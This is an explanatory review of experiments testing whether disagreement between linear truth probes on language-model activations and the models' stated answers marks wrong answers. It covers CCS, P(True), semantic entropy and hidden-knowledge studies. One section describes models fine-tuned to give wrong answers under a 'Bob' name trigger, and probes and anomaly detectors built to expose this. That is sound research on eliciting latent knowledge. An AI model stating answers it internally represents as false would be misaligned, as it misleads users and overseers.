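# Does disagreement among language-model truth probes mark wrong answers? The experimental evidence

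## How truth is read from a language model, and what disagreement can show

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Models often write false statements, and these read as fluently as true ones. Checking every claim against the facts is slow, so researchers have tried to judge truth using the model itself. They use the text it writes, the probabilities behind that text, and the numbers the network computes to produce those probabilities. Each yields a truth signal, which is any score meant to indicate whether a statement or an answer is true.

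These signals sometimes conflict. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model put high probability on "yes", though Sting is a singer who was in the band The Police. A classifier fitted to the same model's internal numbers rated "no" more likely. If such conflicts fell mostly on questions that models get wrong, they would be an easy way to flag likely errors. Whether they do depends on what each signal measures and on some arithmetic that holds whatever the experiments find.

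### Activations, layers and probes

Language models process text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer updates. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). The model turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then rescales the logits into probabilities.

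A truth probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts truth or correctness. Most are linear. For an activation h the probe computes

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call w a truth direction. They usually take h at the last token of the statement, because that position can draw on everything before it.

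What a probe tracks depends a good deal on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to simple statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 on, these probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes mislabelled almost all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A single direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. An early-layer probe can therefore score very well on its own test set while tracking something other than truth.

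It is less clear why a truth direction forms. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In their training data, true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones, so telling the two apart helps a model predict the text that follows. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

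### Signals taken from the output

The stated answer is what the model writes. Experimenters either let it write freely and search the text for a verdict, or force a choice by comparing only how likely it is to write each of two permitted words. The two methods can give different results because a free reply may contain neither word.

When a model must answer "yes" or "no", the output margin determines its answer. The margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write it as m = u·h, where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the weights the model uses to score the two words. The answer is "yes" if m is positive and "no" if it is negative. The margin is therefore a linear readout of an activation, with weights that come from the model's own training rather than from a probe.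 It also carries more information than the answer, since margins of 0.1 and 8 both produce "yes".

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measures P(True) by having a model answer a question, then showing it the question again with the proposed answer and asking whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option (A). If the model answers "yes" to the Sting question but P(True) is 0.2, the two signals conflict. P(True) also depends on the format of the prompt. Without worked examples, it tended to be near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved its calibration, and listing several of the model's other sampled answers helped P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones on short-answer tasks.

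Entropy over sampled answers measures how much the model's answers vary. *Semantic entropy*, the version in widest use here, takes three steps, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sets out: sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. Suppose ten samples on Sting split into seven "no" and three "yes". Estimating p(c) from those counts gives an entropy of about 0.61 with natural logarithms. Ten samples of "yes" give zero, even though all ten are wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, are explicit about this limit. Their target is the arbitrary error, the kind that changes with the random seed, and they note that the method does not help when a model is consistently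 wrong.

Entropy also differs from the other signals in that it doesn't indicate whether an answer is true or false. It can show that a "yes" is uncertain but can't contradict it. It is relevant here mostly as a competing method, because it can flag likely errors without a probe.

### Supervised probes

A supervised probe learns from examples labelled true or false. Some experimenters label statements they put in the prompt, while others label whether the model's own answer was correct. On a yes/no question, the two approaches give partly interchangeable results, because giving the answer "yes" a 20% chance of being correct amounts to predicting "no".

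Logistic regression, the standard way to fit such a probe, chooses w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. A simpler method averages the activations of the true examples, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call the difference of means, θ, a mass-mean probe and explain why its direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds. Suppose truth lies along one direction in activation space, and an unrelated feature varies along another direction that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature because the tilt separates the training examples more cleanly. The difference of means does not tilt, as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false examples. Some tilt is useful when the test data are of the same kind as the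 training data, so for that case Marks and Tegmark multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

Two probes can therefore be about equally accurate and still point in different directions. In one test on LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's true/false output moved towards its level for true statements. The mass-mean direction moved it 77% of the way and the logistic regression direction 13%, although both classified the statements with similar accuracy. Classifying by class means loses little performance compared with a trained probe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced activations to a handful of dimensions and classified each activation by its distance to the two class means. Across nine models, this method was within 0.02 AUROC (a measure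 of ranking, defined below) of a trained linear probe.

### Unsupervised probes

When people label a probe's training data, their mistakes get into the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a property of truth that few other features share.

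The method begins with a contrast pair, the same question completed once with each answer. Call "Is Sting a police officer? Yes" x⁺ and "Is Sting a police officer? No" x⁻. The obvious difference between the two activations is the last word, which is of no interest. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and does the same on the "no" side. A linear probe then maps each half to a probability p of being true, and the fitting procedure minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

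L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, but a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would satisfy it. The confidence term rules out that probe by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. CCS needs both terms because a probe that gives 0 to everything would satisfy the confidence term alone. The final score for "yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If the Sting pair gets p(x⁺) = 0.1 and p(x⁻) = 0.8, each term equals 0.01, the score for "yes" is 0.15, and the verdict is "no".

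The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings in their evaluation and kept the more accurate one. This choice matters for a study of disagreement because reversing the sign turns every agreement with the stated answer into a disagreement. The loss is also low for any feature that flips cleanly between the two halves of a pair, so CCS can fit features other than truth.

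Burns and colleagues found that principal component analysis (PCA) does nearly as well as CCS. They took the difference between the two adjusted activations in each pair, used PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and classified each pair by which side of zero it fell on along that direction. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 70.1% for PCA, 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance the two labels, and 83.7% for supervised logistic regression.

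### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, and a poor cut-off can hide a good signal. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, as with the early-layer probes on negated statements. Papers differ in what they count as a positive case. Farquhar and colleagues count wrong answers, so their average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time.

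A signal is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are right. Kadavath and colleagues measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into ten equal-sized bins and averaging the gap between stated probability and actual frequency. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

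Villuri and colleagues show that a model can rank conclusions well by validity even when its yes-or-no answers are no better than chance. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. Yet its output margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, although all the margins were on the "yes" side of zero. A perfect probe would have disagreed with the model on 600 items, all of them model errors, but much of the information needed to find those errors was already in the output. The set of disagreement items (questions on which two signals give different verdicts) therefore depends on each signal's cut-off as well as the information it contains.

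### The arithmetic of a yes/no question

When two signals disagree on a question with two possible answers, only one of which is right, exactly one signal is wrong. Their error rates on such questions therefore add up to 100%. If both signals beat chance overall, their error rates must add up to less than 100% on the questions where they agree. Some link between disagreement and error is therefore guaranteed, and finding one in an experiment does not by itself reveal anything about the model. The link also does not identify which signal is wrong.

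Every item falls into one of four groups: both signals right, both wrong, only the probe right, only the answer right. The probe's accuracy is the share with both right plus the share with only the probe right. The answer's accuracy is the share with both right plus the share with only the answer right. Subtracting one from the other removes the common part:

accuracy(probe) − accuracy(answer) = P(probe right, answer wrong) − P(probe wrong, answer right)

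The two terms on the right are the two kinds of disagreement item. The stated answer is therefore wrong on most disagreement items if, and only if, the probe is the more accurate signal overall. Writing D for the share of items on which the signals disagree, the same algebra gives the exact proportion:

P(answer wrong, given disagreement) = ½ + [accuracy(probe) − accuracy(answer)] / 2D

On a set of yes/no questions, the two accuracies and the disagreement rate are enough to calculate how often the answer is the wrong one when there is a disagreement. The calculation doesn't assume independence.

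*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that report all four groups. Qwen3-1.7B judged whether responses to science questions met given criteria, and the paper compares its written verdicts with those of a supervised probe on 4,518 such decisions. Both were right on 51.3%, only the probe on 33.0%, only the written verdict on 7.8%, and neither on 7.9%. The probe was therefore 84.3% accurate and the written verdict 59.1%, a gap of 25.2 points. Where exactly one of the two was right, the written verdict was wrong 81% of the time. The reference labels came from another model, GPT-4o, and the probe was trained on labels from the same source, so part of its advantage may come from matching GPT-4o's judgments.

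How well disagreement marks wrong answers depends on how accurate the probe and the stated answer are, and on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the stated answer is right on 80% of questions and there are three probes. Two make errors independently of the answer's errors, while the third errs only on questions that the answer also gets wrong.

| Probe | Items in disagreement | Answer wrong on those | Answer wrong on the rest | Answer errors caught | AUROC of disagreement as an error flag |
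|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 26% | 69% | 2.7% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 60% accurate, independent errors | 44% | 27% | 14% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 90% accurate, errors only where the answer also errs | 10% | 100% | 11% | 50% | 0.75 |

In the top row, the probe is right and the answer wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of items, and the probe is wrong and the answer right on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree on 26% of items, and the answer is wrong in 18/26 = 69% of those cases. They agree on the other 74%. Both are wrong on 2% of all items, so the answer is wrong in 2.7% of the cases where they agree.

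Disagreement with the 60% probe raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 27%, so a paper could truthfully report an association. But anyone who switched to the probe's verdict on those items would be wrong 73% of the time. The third probe disagrees only when the answer is wrong, but it misses half of the errors because it makes the same mistakes on those questions. A shared misconception would produce this pattern. The association can even reverse. For example, a 70% probe that errs on every question the answer gets wrong, and on some others, disagrees only where the answer is right.

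With more than two possible answers, the identity still holds, but two signals can disagree and both be wrong, so rejecting the stated answer no longer identifies the right one. Verdicts also leave out confidence. A probe at 51% "no" and a model at 51% "yes" disagree as much, by this count, as a pair at 99% each, though a different random seed might make the first pair agree.

An experiment on disagreement has to show three things. The first is which signal is wrong when the two differ. This requires the accuracy of both on the same items, so showing that a probe does better than chance is not enough. The second is what share of the model's errors disagreement catches, since a flag that is always right may still miss half of them. The third is that disagreement detects errors better than the model's own confidence, which requires no labels and no access to activations. *Legible Failures*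 (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses three such baselines: the gap between the two highest logits, the share of 16 sampled answers that match the most common one, and the entropy of the output distribution. A probe that flags only the answers these measures already mark as doubtful takes extra work and adds little.

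## When a probe and the stated answer differ

By 2023, some researchers were describing conflicts like the one over Sting as a kind of lying, in which the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. Liu and colleagues tested this interpretation by checking how confident the probe and the stated answer each were when they conflicted. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models that are weak by present standards, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

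Every test item was a choice between two answers. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people had typed into a search engine. SciQ consists of science exam questions, for which Liu and colleagues kept the right answer and one wrong one. CREAK consists of true and false factual claims written by crowdworkers. The stated answer was the option the model rated more probable. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation, fitted separately to labelled training examples from each dataset.

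| Dataset and model | Stated answer | Probe | Weighted mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the stated answer in all six cases. By the accuracy identity, the stated answer was therefore wrong on more than half of the disagreement items in each case, but the size of that majority varies widely. For GPT-J on BoolQ, if the probe and the stated answer made errors independently, they would disagree on 47% of the questions, and the stated answer would be wrong on 50.7% of those. Siding with the probe on those questions would then be about as accurate as choosing at random.

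On CREAK, the same calculation suggests that GPT-J's answer is wrong in 71% of its disagreements with the probe, and the figure is at least 63% however the errors overlap. But GPT-J's accuracy was 50.4%, about chance, so a coin toss in place of its answer would also be wrong in 71% of disagreements with this probe. With the prompt that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-J's answers carried little or no information about whether a claim was true, so the probe's disagreement with them meant little. Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt template per experiment and thought that better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

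"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) describes three patterns of disagreement between a probe and a model's stated answer. In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer high probability, while the probe is close to 50/50. In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the stated answer are each more accurate on a different subset of the questions, and the probe is more accurate overall if its subset is larger. "Deception" is the narrow case in which both are confident and only the probe is right. The quotation marks are the paper's own, since the term refers to a pattern of scores and makes no claim about what the models intend.

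In most disagreements, the probe, the stated answer, or both were uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and in those the probe was wrong and the answer right nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors. Calibration explains much of this pattern. The probes' confidence matched their accuracy well on all three datasets, while GPT-J's probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. A typical disagreement therefore involved one confident signal and one that was close to undecided.

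If the probe were right whenever the two differed, nothing could be gained by listening to the answer as well. Liu and colleagues checked this by mixing the two probabilities,

p(mix) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(answer)

with the weight λ chosen on 500 held-out examples. The mix beat the probe in four of the six cases. The gains on BoolQ and CREAK were tiny, but on SciQ the mix took GPT-J from 88.6% to 90.5%, so a fair number of the probe's errors there were on questions that the model's output could put right.

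The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, its stated answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ. At least some of the probe's earlier advantage therefore came from training on the task, rather than from truth that the model represented but left out of its output.

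### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A two-way question lets a signal do well by rejecting a single weak alternative. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test, which also gives a definition of what it means for a model to know a fact. The definition is relative to a scoring method S that gives a number to each proposed answer. Take every pair made up of one correct answer a and one plausible but incorrect answer b. Knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

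K = (pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (all pairs)

By this definition, a model has *hidden knowledge* if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer by hand for the 64% of questions where it did not appear. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked every answer right or wrong. The internal score came from a supervised probe. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

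One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
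| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, although Gemma did not write "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts. But K, like AUROC, does not depend on a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would label all six answers false, including both correct ones.

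Averaged over the three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. This is a relative difference, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller run with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B. P(True) was the best output score in every setting and is the reason Llama's gap is so small. Villuri and colleagues go further and argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

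On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%.

To keep the probe from learning these facts from its own training data, Gekhman and colleagues used different people, books and products in the training and test questions. They also fitted classifiers to the words of each question and answer, without using the model's deeper layers. These classifiers scored about 50% on a balanced test set, the level of chance, while the probe scored 64%. The probe's signal therefore comes from the model, but 64% is a modest accuracy for judging individual answers.

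The practical gain was modest too. The models' ordinary answers, produced by taking the likeliest token at each step (*greedy decoding*), were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for choosing the most frequent answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have given 44.3%. The probe's advantage was much larger when ranking pairs than when choosing answers, partly because the choice is wrong if even one wrong candidate scores highest. Adding the reference answers missing from the samples raised the probe's figure to 32.0%, but those answers aren't available outside an experiment.

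### Which errors a probe can correct

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers and had broken the results down by the kind of error the model makes. They read the activations at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.85 at the answer tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

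They then grouped the questions by the pattern of answers in the 30 samples. The table shows the accuracy of three ways of choosing an answer, again for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

| The 30 samples | Greedy answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Right and wrong answers about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, the right one at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |
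| One wrong answer at least half the time, the right one at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| One wrong answer at least half the time, the right one never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The probe picked Blaenavon. On questions like this, the probe was right 53% of the time, compared with 15% for picking one of the model's answers at random.

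The most frequent answer scores 0% on these questions by definition, since they are the ones where a wrong answer dominates. In the top row, where the model is mostly right, following the probe instead of the most frequent answer lowers the score by ten points. Someone who sees the two differ can't tell which row the question belongs to without knowing the right answer. Over all questions, the probe scored four points higher than the most frequent answer.

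Even that small lead depends on the model and the task. On TriviaQA, the base version of Mistral-7B, before instruction tuning, did slightly worse with the probe (62%) than with its greedy answer (63%) or its most frequent one (65%). On arithmetic word problems, the same model scored 25% with greedy decoding, 49% with its most frequent answer and 60% with the probe. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a baseline computed from the output logits, except when the two tasks required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

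Choosing among sampled answers cannot help when none of them is right. This was the case for the questions where Gekhman and colleagues supplied the correct answer themselves, and it is also the case when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Orgad and colleagues found that such consistent errors are also harder to recognise from activations. Probes trained to predict the type of error on TriviaQA identified "consistently incorrect" questions with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the model, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for "consistently correct" ones.

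### Errors put there on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers inferred from the probe whether the model "had" the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, removed that doubt by training models to make specific errors, so they knew the right answer, the wrong answer and the reason for it. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to follow a specific wrong rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given 13 + 24 = 47, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob.

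They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe can fit its training data perfectly by tracking either one. Bob's prompts separate the two. Mallen and colleagues measured how far a probe's AUROC rises from a floor, the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, towards a ceiling, the score of a probe that reads the truth in Alice's contexts:

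gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling AUROC. In a harder version, the probe learned only from Alice's easiest questions and was scored on Bob's hardest ones. Its AUROC was 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. So a probe could usually find the right answer even when these models gave Bob's wrong one.

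Under Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Two probes that are equally accurate on Alice's questions can therefore disagree on Bob's, with one classifying the model's false answers as false and the other classifying them as true. Mallen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the earliest layer that came close to the best accuracy on the kind of question used for training.

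They also tried to detect Bob's prompts without deciding who was right. A detector measured how unusual the pattern of probe scores across all layers was compared with the pattern on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. This is a very good result for detecting the context in which a model becomes unreliable, but detecting individual wrong answers is a different task.

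The main limit on this evidence is that the models were trained to answer correctly for Alice as well as wrongly for Bob, so they had to keep some way of working out the truth. A model that gets an ordinary question wrong may never have learned the answer, in which case a probe can't detect it.

A probe can also recover the right answer directly when the model gets it wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model choosing from about 50 candidate answers picked the right one only about a quarter of the time. A linear probe on the last layer, trained only on the trials the model got wrong, recovered the correct candidate in 73.9% of them, compared with about 2% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the information reached the last layer but the model did not use it in its output. It does not show how to settle a disagreement, though, because a probe trained only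 on errors doesn't show how often it would contradict a correct answer.

Some probes that contradict a model's text are trained to predict the model's answer rather than the truth. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their probe read the activations partway through this text and predicted which of four options the model would finally choose. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the choice near the beginning, long before another model could find an answer in the text, so the conflict was one of timing. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, predictions from DeepSeek-R1's text and from its activations improved together. If the model's final choice was wrong, a perfect probe of this kind would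 predict that wrong option.

### Right on the facts, wrong on the question

A model's answers can also conflict with each other, which researchers can detect without access to its activations. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. The questions used different wordings and asked about the fact in both directions (for example, which band played its first concert at this club, and where did this band play its first concert?).

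The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. A fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four, so part of this gap follows from the definitions. But when Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. Models also did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they only had to recognise it among four options. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge in the experiments of Gekhman and Orgad may also consist of facts that the right prompt could bring out without a probe.

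In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of conflict in errors of comparison. They use "probe" to mean a direct question put to the model, not a classifier. Their Scientist QA test has 2,925 items. Each item describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, adds a decisive fact that rules out one of them, and asks which of the two it is. Two separate direct questions then check whether the model has the decisive fact right for each candidate. In the paper's illustration, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" fits Enrico Fermi and excludes Albert Einstein. A model could answer both direct questions correctly and still choose Einstein.

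| Model and setting | Comparison wrong | Both direct questions right | Comparison wrong when both are right | Comparison wrong otherwise | Share of comparison errors with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% | 28.86% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% |
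| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 79.28% | 6.04% | 27.89% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 97.74% | 2.59% | 27.27% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% | 37.20% | 53.00% |

With low thinking effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both direct questions correctly in 60.66% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist. Ignorance of the decisive fact therefore doesn't explain most of its errors on this test. When Hu and colleagues put full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could compare facts given in the prompt but had trouble when they had to retrieve and compare them in one step.

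Claude answered both direct questions correctly on 76.34% of all items, but on only 60.66% of the items where its comparison was wrong. It was right on both facts but wrong on the comparison in 14.5% of items, and the reverse mismatch, a correct comparison despite at least one missed fact, was about as common at 14.3%. Guessing accounts for some of these correct comparisons, since a guess between two names is right half the time. With high thinking effort, the two figures were 2.3% and 9.8%. The direct answers are therefore no more certain to be right than the comparison they are supposed to check, and at high effort they were wrong more often.

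Hu and colleagues also tested several existing error detectors on Scientist QA, using answers from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three detectors that read the model's hidden states had AUROCs between 0.569 and 0.657. Three based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, ranged from 0.528 to 0.580, because the model was often confident in its wrong answers. On the items where the model had both facts right, the best hidden-state detector reached 0.730. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles reached 0.987, but it was given the facts and didn't have to extract them from the model.

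## How much of the gap is already in the output probabilities

The output margin may already show that a model's answer is doubtful, so a probe that correctly contradicts the answer may add no information beyond what is in the output. Villuri and colleagues therefore compared probes with the margin as well as with the answer.

### A logic test with one-word answers

Qwen3-0.6B classified 1,200 conclusions built from 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps. Each structure appears in 20 subject areas, giving 600 sets of premises. The model receives the premises and a proposed conclusion, then outputs one word indicating whether the conclusion follows. Each set appears twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a false version that differs by a single edit. In 527 cases the edit reverses a statement, for instance by adding "not". In 46 it replaces part of the conclusion with something else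 from the premises. In the other 27 it exchanges items between the two halves of the conclusion, so that "the app builds and the module passes" becomes "the module builds and the app passes".

The one-word format matters because a classifier can flag a longer answer as wrong from a fragment or broken formatting, without evaluating the logic. One-word answers remove these cues, since every "yes" looks the same.

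For each of 30 structures, Villuri and colleagues fitted probes to the other 29 and tested them on the one left out. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, so a probe couldn't score well by memorizing which conclusion goes with which proof. On Qwen3-0.6B, the probe reached 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin.

Part of that 0.964 AUROC doesn't depend on logic, because many of the false conclusions sound implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the proposed conclusion, a probe still reached 0.817, and 0.933 on negated conclusions. On a small set of false conclusions that swap who does what to whom, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.592, while the probe on the full prompt reached 0.915. The activations do carry information about whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but the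 overall AUROC overstates how much.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

Qwen3-0.6B always said "yes" because its margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and no conclusion, however bad, brought one down that far. Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a constant τ:

answer "yes" if m > τ, otherwise "no"

They fitted τ on 29 structures at a time and got about 2.93. This one number raised accuracy on the held-out structures from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

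The median version is a useful alternative to a probe. It changes half of the answers from "yes" to "no", and by the accuracy identity, the original answer was wrong on 81% of those. The items where the model's answers disagree with its own recentred margins are therefore mostly errors, and finding them doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Putting worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Four examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after), so the examples mainly shifted the margins and barely improved their ranking. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins came close to that, so the extra reasoning probably does more than shift them.

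The offset also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while each model's margin AUROC varied much less than its accuracy. Rewording a question can therefore create or remove many disagreement items, even if the model ranks true and false conclusions about as well as before.

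A new cut-off can't fix a reversed ranking. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, its margin AUROC fell to 0.03 under one ordering of the options, meaning the margin almost always ranked unsupported conclusions above supported ones.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

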